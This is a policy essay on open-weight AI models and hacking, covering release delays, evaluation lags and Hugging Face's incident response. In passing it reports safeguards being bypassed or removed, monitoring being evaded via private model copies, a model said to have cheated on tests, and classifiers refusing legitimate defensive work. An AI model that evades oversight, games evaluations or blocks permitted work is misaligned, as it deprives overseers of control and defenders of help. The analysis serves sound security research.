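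DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as GLM-5.2, but at these prices it could succeed 38 times less often and still cost no more per victim. A weak, cheap model could therefore do more damage than a strong, expensive one if there are enough poorly defended targets. Lower prices also make such attacks affordable to more people, which worried the researchers in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

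The calculation leaves out the attacker's time, the cost of finding targets and the risk of arrest. It also uses the prices developers advertise for their own hosted services, where they can see what customers do with the model. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware instead. Saxe says GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which are high-end data-centre chips, and a gang would have to keep them in use to match the advertised prices. Saxe expects criminals to solve this by selling one another access to privately run models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

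One reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that malicious users had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as readily as Anthropic's Claude Code, given how capable the DeepSeek models already were. The reader suggested that large models are hard to set up and that renting them is risky because the company hosting them may monitor their use. If so, low prices alone have not been enough to move attackers to open-weight models, and the black market Saxe describes would remove those obstacles.

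### Attacks that nobody sees being prepared

A hacker who uses a closed model leaves a record with the company that runs it. Even if nobody notices at the time, investigators can later learn the hacker's methods, aims and targets from the logs. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents before GLM-5.2 came out, and that the new model removed that risk for anyone with the equipment to run it.

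If attackers used open models, defenders would lose both the chance to ban their accounts and a source of information about their methods. Saxe cites two reports in which Anthropic described criminals and spies using its models to carry out much of an intrusion. Other organisations could learn from those cases because Anthropic could monitor its own service. If the same people had used a private copy of GLM-5.2, defenders would have had to work out what happened from traces on the victims' machines, which may not show which model the attackers used, or whether they used one at all.

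Monitoring is far from reliable, and it produced only ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions. OALABS understood the Addis Ababa case because the man carelessly left his files, including his CV, on a hacked server. But monitoring still provides an imperfect record, which is more than outsiders get when an attacker runs a private copy of a model.

For the same reason, the lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than it would be for a closed model. It could mean that few criminals use the model, or that they use it and nobody can tell.

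### Z.ai's two-week delay

With GLM-5.3, Z.ai has responded to these worries more fully than any other developer of open-weight models. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and on 14 August it said the model was capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen noted that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on one test. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. These included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

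Z.ai also argued that releasing the model would help defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". According to Axios, the company claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the core of the Linux operating system, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

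This was an improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no safety framework. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. The delay let partners look for flaws before criminals had private copies, and gave everyone else a rough idea of when criminals would get them.

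Once the weights were released, screening and monitoring covered only Z.ai's own service, where these measures may still catch some careless offenders. Downloaded copies keep their refusal training, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that it was a weak barrier in GLM-5.3 to begin with.

The two-week delay was also too short for much outside checking or repair. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. A partner who found a serious flaw on the first day of the delay would normally have given the software's maker 90 days to fix it, so criminals could have the model for eleven weeks before that deadline. A longer delay would have helped more, but perhaps not much more for open-source software, because maintainers were slow to patch the flaws Glasswing found.

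## The view that open models help defenders and the danger is overstated

Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. By 6 October little seemed to have changed, and Nathan Lambert concluded that people had exaggerated the danger of open-weight models that are good at hacking. Others who share his view add that defenders need such models, because a closed model may refuse to help them or its developer may have to withdraw it. If both claims are right, restricting open-weight models would prevent little harm and deprive defenders of a useful tool. There is better evidence that defenders need these models than that the danger has been exaggerated.

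### Lambert's argument

Lambert thought that people had treated Mythos Preview as a new class of cyber weapon that would destabilise society if it reached the wrong hands. He tested this idea using GLM-5.3, which he judged to have crossed the same threshold of ability, and saw little public evidence of a change more than a month after its release. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that such a leak would have clearly increased the number of security incidents and been bad for society, but that it would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

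He also wrote that his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure and do unprecedented harm. Based on the evidence he had, he thought these opponents were "set up to be wrong".

Some critics replied that nobody had predicted a true disaster, so on 30 October Lambert quoted three statements from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that if criminals or hostile states got Mythos, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected the model to give attackers zero-days for essentially all software, and wrote that "it would be chaos". Lambert found Mowshowitz's statement the most reasonable of the three.

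These quotations only partly support Lambert. Anthropic's is hedged, and none of the three includes a timeframe for the harm. Lambert says his complaint is also about how people interpreted the warnings, especially in the US government. That may be a fair criticism of the public debate, but it makes the prediction's accuracy harder to judge.

### What 39 quiet days can show

Lambert wrote 39 days after the planned release of GLM-5.3. A period that short without a disaster can rule out very little. If the model causes disasters at random, at a steady average rate of *r* a year from its release, the chance of seeing none in the first 39 days is e^(−39*r*/365).

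| Average rate of disasters | Chance of none in 39 days |
|---|---|
| One a year | 90% |
| One every three months | 65% |
| One a month | 28% |
| One a week | 0.4% |

The quiet period is therefore strong evidence that disasters don't happen every week, but almost no evidence about whether they happen every year. Even these figures overstate the support for Lambert's view, because attackers need time to set up a new model and choose targets. If that took 30 days, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no disasters in this period at an average rate of one a month.

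Software had also changed between April and August. If the repairs made in those months prevented attacks, the quiet in September shows that the head start worked, and it is little evidence of what a leak in April would have done. Lambert could answer that maintainers had patched only about one in six of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. That answer is good for open-source software maintained by volunteers, but weaker for a product like Firefox, where Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws before anyone could download a comparable model.

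Another explanation for the quiet, which one reader offered in a discussion on Interconnects, is that people were already using open-weight models to hack companies, and only the models' limited ability was keeping the damage down. If so, the damage would grow once open-weight models caught up.

Attacks that use private copies of open models are hard to trace, but this matters less for the strongest prediction, that infrastructure will rapidly collapse. People would notice closed hospitals or halted payments without knowing which model the attacker used. The weeks without such disruptions are therefore evidence against a rapid collapse, though they may not settle questions about ordinary crime.

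Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that AI has been able to help people write convincing scams for a few years, and that attackers haven't completely revolutionised their operations with it. A few years is a much better test than 39 days. He suspects that attackers have less reason than defenders to adopt new tools, since a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. But the same reasoning suggests that unskilled attackers have the most to gain from AI, and we can learn little about them from Saxe's example of a skilled team.

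Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a different reason not to restrict open-weight models yet. People can see the harm from criminal hacking as it grows, and although it might cost billions of dollars, governments would still be around to respond. Waiting for evidence would be foolish with a superintelligent AI planning a takeover, because it would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. The argument for tolerating uncertainty is reasonable, although a government response could only cover later releases.

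### Lambert's second thoughts

Later in October, software makers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities and reports of hacks increased. On 25 October, Lambert (2026) and his co-host Florian Brand discussed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* whether they had been wrong, and why cybersecurity experts talked about recent events so differently from AI experts. In a partial answer published five days later, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

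He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and he thought only the first had happened. People were finding far more critical vulnerabilities in popular tools, but they were also building fixes. He even saw a report that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working.

Lambert's other reason was that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He accepted that this could have serious consequences, but a criminal would still have to put such a site online and get people to visit it.

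He regretted using the word "fine", writing that it understates the problem for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also wrote that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly described a new era of instability. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He noted that the chaos had so far been confined to those running large digital products, but that this could change. He said his own view had been closer to the idea that open models "are providing balance".

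This revision makes Lambert's position easier to defend but harder to test. He never gave numbers to distinguish an acceleration from a step change, so a doubling of serious incidents might count as either. The strain on responders is also ambiguous, because they may have been coping in October, but an already stretched team has less capacity for the next emergency. He had been more cautious in April, when he conceded on Interconnects that the hacking risk was far more tangible than the risks people had raised about earlier models such as GPT-4.

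### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best evidence that open-weight models help defenders comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, first flagged the intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly.

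The security team first sent this material to frontier models through the developers' commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face does not name the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, which was the public version of Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

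The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. AI agents built on the model used the log to reconstruct the order of events, list the traces the intruder had left, identify the login credentials it had reached, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Identifying the credentials was especially useful because stolen credentials usually work until someone cancels them. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, and rebuilt the compromised machines.

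Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but this is its own estimate, and it published no comparison with another model. Some reports have also given GLM-5.2 too much credit. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis.

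### Refusals

Hugging Face was refused help partly because of a deliberate choice by developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's output, and block anything that looks like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin stops more dangerous requests but also turns away more honest users.

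Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. At the end of June it added a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. About two weeks later, Hugging Face was trying to analyse its logs. Hugging Face didn't say whether the new classifier caused the problem, but a log full of live attack code would be hard for any such filter to classify correctly.

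Other defenders have had similar trouble, with many getting high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders also risk having their accounts flagged during an emergency. They could then lose access to the tool while the intruder was still inside.

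Others have drawn much broader conclusions from the episode than Hugging Face did. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used it to argue that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, called the episode a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts, but would put more effort into holding people responsible for how they use AI.

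Ng also emphasizes that the attacker was a closed model. This part of his argument is weak because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for its test. The attack shows what OpenAI's models can do without safeguards, and an equally capable open-weight model could do the same once someone removed its refusals. Uren (2026) draws this conclusion in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. He opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models because they fill a gap left by American laboratories, but he thinks they will soon be able to carry out a similar attack.

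Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to check it before an emergency. The company's business is built on open models and Delangue has spoken against restricting them, which makes its statement about safety measures more persuasive.

### Confidentiality

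Even if the closed models had not refused the requests, Hugging Face would have had to send its logs to the companies that run them. The logs contained credentials that the intruder had collected, some of which might still have worked. Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside its own systems by running GLM-5.2 itself.

A hospital would have further reason for caution because its logs may contain patient details. It could remove the sensitive parts before sending the logs out, but that takes time while an intruder is active, and someone has to know which parts are sensitive. The hospital could skip this step if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

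Most hospitals could not do what Hugging Face did, though, because few organisations have the hardware to run GLM-5.2 or staff who can build agents with it. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would do for companies without expensive hardware. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough, but gave no test results, and the computers would presumably need a compressed copy of the model. It may be more realistic for a hospital to hire a security firm that already has an open-weight model set up. The logs would then leave the hospital, but they would go to a company it had chosen and had a contract with.

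### Who gets vetted access

Developers' main answer to refusals is to give trusted defenders models with fewer restrictions. In May, two months before the intrusion, OpenAI was already checking defenders' identities and then blocking fewer of their requests, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. So at least one developer of closed models had a way to help a company like Hugging Face, if it had been approved beforehand.

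Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that no list drawn up in advance can include everyone who will need help. By his account, Project Glasswing covered about 150 invited organisations, chosen in consultation with the US government from cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face was in neither group, so it had only Fable 5 when it was attacked. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme. Yadav points out that this may help Hugging Face but won't help the next victim.

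Yadav is also worried about poorer countries. Anthropic doesn't publish the list of Glasswing members, and he says that most of the developing world has no way to get on it. If someone attacked a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, its staff would have to defend it with whatever tools were publicly available. He concludes that most countries should build their cyber defence on open models, which others see as a fallback.

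Small teams in rich countries can have a similar problem. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that tighter safeguards, and passing security questions to a weaker model, make it harder for startups and independent researchers to invent new defences. New security tools often come from outside the established organisations that make up most of an approved list. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run, though it accepts that keeping out malicious actors may be part of the solution.

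Saxe wants to widen access through closed services, whose providers would monitor use and respond quickly to abuse. He expects attackers to avoid services where dedicated teams are watching them, which would leave defenders with the better tools. The hacker in Addis Ababa used closed models anyway, but was careless, and more capable criminals may well behave as Saxe expects.

### The access order of June 2026

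Even approved defenders can lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred the company from providing either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

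The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On this account, the government took a strong model away from defenders to prevent what people could already do with weaker ones. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had reason to play down the report, but it named the models it had tested, so others can check its finding.

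The government eased the order in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described this as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Anthropic was still working with the government at that point to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including those abroad.

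The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available during the interruption, so most defenders lost only the newest models, and for less than three weeks. Still, the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 lost a tool that Anthropic had chosen to give them, through no fault of their own.

### Dependence on other countries' models

The June order especially worried governments outside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries without a frontier AI developer should treat their access to such models as a national security risk. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the 50 top-ranked models all come from them. Other countries depend on access that a foreign government can cut off within days.

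Attackers do not face the same restriction. They can use open-weight models or misuse closed ones through ordinary accounts. A country's hospitals could therefore lose the best defensive tools while criminals could still attack those hospitals with models almost as good. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally, could have switched off GPS in a crisis.

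Few countries could copy that approach with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski expect training a single large frontier model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and to keep getting more expensive. They think a country could instead keep copies of open-weight models and build enough computing capacity to run them for its government and critical infrastructure, which they estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Each important organisation would also use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and regularly practise switching to the open-weight model.

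This plan is plausible because much defensive work doesn't require the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. Hugging Face's experience supports the first example. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe an older or weaker model as "a floor, not parity", since it may miss flaws that a frontier model would find.

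The plan also has a political weakness. In July, American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on open-weight models. A country can keep the weights it already has, but it may not get the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights themselves rather than rely on a website that could be shut down. Running large models also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

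Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and that the June order may be an exception, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. This seems a good reason to prepare, though it doesn't show how much harm a future order would do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped partway through in June, but no break-in that succeeded because a defender had lost access. They also think a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by spending it on basic security than on training models.

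### What closed models can now offer

OpenAI's expansion of Daybreak in August partly solved the problem Hugging Face had in July. The Blue access level covers malware analysis and incident response, and OpenAI says it removes the filters that can block legitimate work of this kind. A company with Blue access could probably have analysed the logs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The better-known result from the August announcement, that GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced security requests, has less to do with Hugging Face's problem. OpenAI tested the model on requests for things like chains of exploits and ways around login checks. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had carried out 57.3% of them, so approved researchers who need to imitate attackers now get much more help. The test didn't measure the different kind of help a hospital would need to find out which passwords an intruder had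 stolen.

Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak, which makes it more open to small teams than an invitation-only programme. Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models. These conditions are reasonable, but an organisation that first thinks about AI during an attack may not have time to meet them. OpenAI or the US government could also withdraw access later.

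OpenAI has partly addressed confidentiality too. Its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that approved defenders could use its cyber models in their existing Amazon cloud accounts. This should suit a company that already keeps its logs with Amazon, since it wouldn't need to send them to another supplier, but it does not suit an organisation that cannot let its data leave its own buildings.

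Closed models could therefore meet most of the needs Hugging Face described, for defenders who sign up early and are willing to trust a cloud provider. Open-weight models remain the better choice for defenders who weren't approved in time, must keep their data in-house, or can't rely on a foreign government.

### The same weights help attackers

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same kind of abilities that attackers can get. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies made a similar case in a joint statement, which Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, and added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The argument is strongest where attackers already have a strong model and defenders don't. It is weaker where neither side has one, because publishing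 the weights would then give the model to attackers as well as defenders.

Fasano and colleagues raised the same concern about GLM-5.3. Saxe wants American laboratories to release more open-weight models, but he concedes that attackers can remove such a model's safety training and train it further for hacking, which can make it more useful to them than a closed model.

The programmer antirez argues that keeping weights private doesn't remove the danger, because a single malicious employee with access could leak them. He thinks leaks are a bigger risk than releases, since developers publish open models only after testing them, and after similarly capable models have been available for some time. A leak of a frontier model would be worse than a release because defenders would have had less time to prepare, but it might never happen, whereas a planned release is certain to give attackers the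 model.

Hugging Face's experience also supports releasing some open-weight models more than others. The company needed a model that it could run privately and that would read attack code without refusing, but the model didn't need to be able to break into networks. A developer might be able to publish a model that is good at analysing logs but poor at building exploits, although Moonshot's attempt to reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a small effect.

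Defenders can already download GLM-5.2, and no later restriction will take it away from them. The case for releasing a stronger model has to rest on the defensive work that it could do and GLM-5.2 cannot. Some of that work, such as checking whether a flaw is really exploitable, would require the same skills that make the model more useful to attackers.

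## How far open-weight models trail at hacking

Since mid-2026, several groups have estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If a hospital and its software's maker together need five months to write and install a fix, a seven-month lag gives them enough time, but with a four-month lag they finish a month too late.

### How to measure a lag

A tester gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, looks for the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtracts the dates:

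lag = open-weight model's release date − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

*How far behind are open models?* gives a simple example from general benchmarks, in which OpenAI's o1-preview crossed a threshold in September 2024 and the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 crossed it 4.3 months later. That figure could describe the gap in September, when o1-preview came out, or the gap when R1 caught up. Either way, nobody could have known it in September, because a lag can only be measured after the open model catches up. Defenders therefore have to guess how long the current lead will last.

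The method can also make lags look too long. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early by luck.

Lags also move in steps, because leading closed models come out months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If those were the only closed models, an open-weight model released in June 2026 would trail by four months if it scored slightly better than Opus 4.5, and by seven if it scored slightly worse. A three-month difference in lag can therefore come from a very small difference in ability.

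AISI has published the most detailed measurement of the gap. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, found that model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. AsiaOne reports an official American estimate that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate from Epoch AI. Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human expert, estimated that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

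| Tester | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | models from January to September 2025 | internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | length of tasks completed | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several benchmarks combined | 4 months |
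| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | cyber assessment | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

### One model, two lags

AISI's results show two different lags for GLM-5.2. On the 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, which is a lag of four months, from February to June. Each task tests one skill, such as breaking a cipher or taking a program apart, and GLM-5.2 had five attempts at each. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight need a specialist with ten years' experience or more.

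On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average over ten runs as Opus 4.5 had. Opus 4.5 was released in November and GLM-5.2 in June, a gap of seven months, or slightly less by the exact dates. Both calculations use the same open-weight model and release date, so the extra three months come entirely from the choice of test.

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. But an intrusion at a hospital looks much more like the simulated network, so the network figure may be more relevant even though it is less certain. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed the same pattern more strongly. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking, so its lag there must have been at least seven months.

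Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar split using different tests. GLM-5.2 solved three difficult short tasks but none of the long scenarios, in which each step depends on the ones before. It often got through the early stages of an attack but then failed to build on them. The closed models GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar technical skill but did better on the long scenarios. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's main limitation was trouble sustaining a long attack. This is also a plausible explanation for why it stalled on AISI's network.

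### Combining many tests into one score

CAISI avoids choosing between tests by combining them, using a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI publishes, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving any task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, the stronger one has about a 91% chance.

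The formula represents a model's hacking ability as a single number, which doesn't fit GLM-5.2 well because it matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on long ones. A combined lag averages over different skills, so it depends on how many tests of each skill are included. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 mainly on bounded problems, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, which may be why its figure agrees with AISI's for short tasks.

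Epoch AI's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which also measure how well a model builds exploits, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index includes AISI's simulated networks and Irregular's long scenarios too. That could explain part of the difference between Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 and CAISI's estimate of four months.

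The starting date may explain more of the difference. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from "6-7 months ago". That means late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Four months before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August is also late April. On this reading the two groups agree, and Epoch's figure is larger only because it counts back from a date eight weeks after the release.

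If Epoch counted from August, GLM-5.3 would only match closed models from around February, before the jump in April, and the two groups would really disagree. Both ways of measuring the lag are useful. The time between two releases is the head start defenders had. The time since a closed model first had the attackers' current abilities measures how dated those abilities are, and it grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

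All of these comparisons use stronger versions of the closed models than most people can get. CAISI switched off the filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its ability tests to measure the most the models could do. Vetted defenders may have something close to those versions, so the comparisons are a reasonable way to judge their head start. The gap between GLM-5.3 and the closed models is probably smaller for a criminal, because the closed models available to him block some of his requests.

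### Building exploits

GLM-5.3 comes closest to the frontier on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It scores up to 16 points per flaw, with full marks for an exploit that can run any code.

The two government institutes ran this test on Kimi K3 in their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute ran it on GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which also gives scores from CAISI and Z.ai itself.

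| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21% | – | – | 38% | 57% |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | – | – | – |
| Z.ai, August | – | – | 54% | – | – |
| CAISI, September, best of three tries | – | – | 61% | – | – |
| Japan's institute, October | 21% | – | 52% | 33% | – |

Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April, was probably the first closed model to reach the 52% to 54% that GLM-5.3 scored on single tries, since CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 41%. If so, the lag is 4.7 months measured to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, or 4.2 months measured to the announcement two weeks earlier.

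The gap was even smaller in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. Two equally good models making 410 independent attempts each would differ by six or more successes more often than not, so this result gives no real evidence that Mythos Preview is better at the task. The Japanese result is more useful because it comes from a body that doesn't sell a competing model. GLM-5.3 gained full control over what the program did next in eight of the 41 cases, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

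These scores may overstate newer models' abilities. The flaws are real and public, and so are many of the fixes and explanations of how to exploit them, so a model that finished training in summer 2026 may have been trained on more of the answers than one that finished the previous winter. The Japanese institute couldn't tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or reproduced them from its training data. The institute also ran V8 on its own, without the other protections of a complete browser, so success on ExploitBench doesn't show that a model can break into someone's computer. However, Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, got GLM-5.3 to go further and produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox.

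### How much the test set-up matters

The Japanese institute's first attempt would have led to the opposite conclusion. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 2.80. When the institute checked the records, it found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks.

The fault was in the software that passes tasks and results to the model. The institute corrected three settings, which mostly affected whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved much less, from 2.80 to 3.37. Anyone relying on the first run alone would have concluded that open-weight models had got worse at hacking over the summer.

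A poor set-up is more likely to lower an open-weight model's score, because the developer of a closed model controls how it runs. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models for this kind of reason. CAISI took more precautions with GLM-5.2, running the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and then checking that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had published. Attackers can take as long as they like to find settings that work, so a low score for an open-weight model should count as a minimum estimate of its ability.

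Better supporting software might shrink the gap, but it is harder to say by how much, because closed models would benefit too. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's software solved 35. The article takes this as a sign that software changes the outcome, which may be right, but the two results also come from different models, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the software.

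### Sustaining a long attack

Open-weight models improved quickly at long attacks during the summer, but they remained further behind on these than on exploits. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of AISI's 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten tries. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

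Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's long scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model with public results still scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve some in early 2026. Kimi K3 therefore solved one roughly half a year after the first closed models did.

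GLM-5.3 then solved three of the 13 scenarios at least once. Closed models' published scores use a stricter measure, the share of all runs that succeed. Even if GLM-5.3 had solved those three scenarios on every try, and Irregular had run each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 would have scored only 23%, compared with the 29.2% Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. So if the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview at long attacks, probably by a lot, although it had nearly caught up at exploits.

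These results give a rough lag for long attacks. GLM-5.3 scored below Mythos Preview, so a closed model must have reached GLM-5.3's level by April at the latest, at least 4.7 months earlier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular compared its results with a progression that started with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That would make the lag eight months at most. By October the frontier had moved much further, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne.

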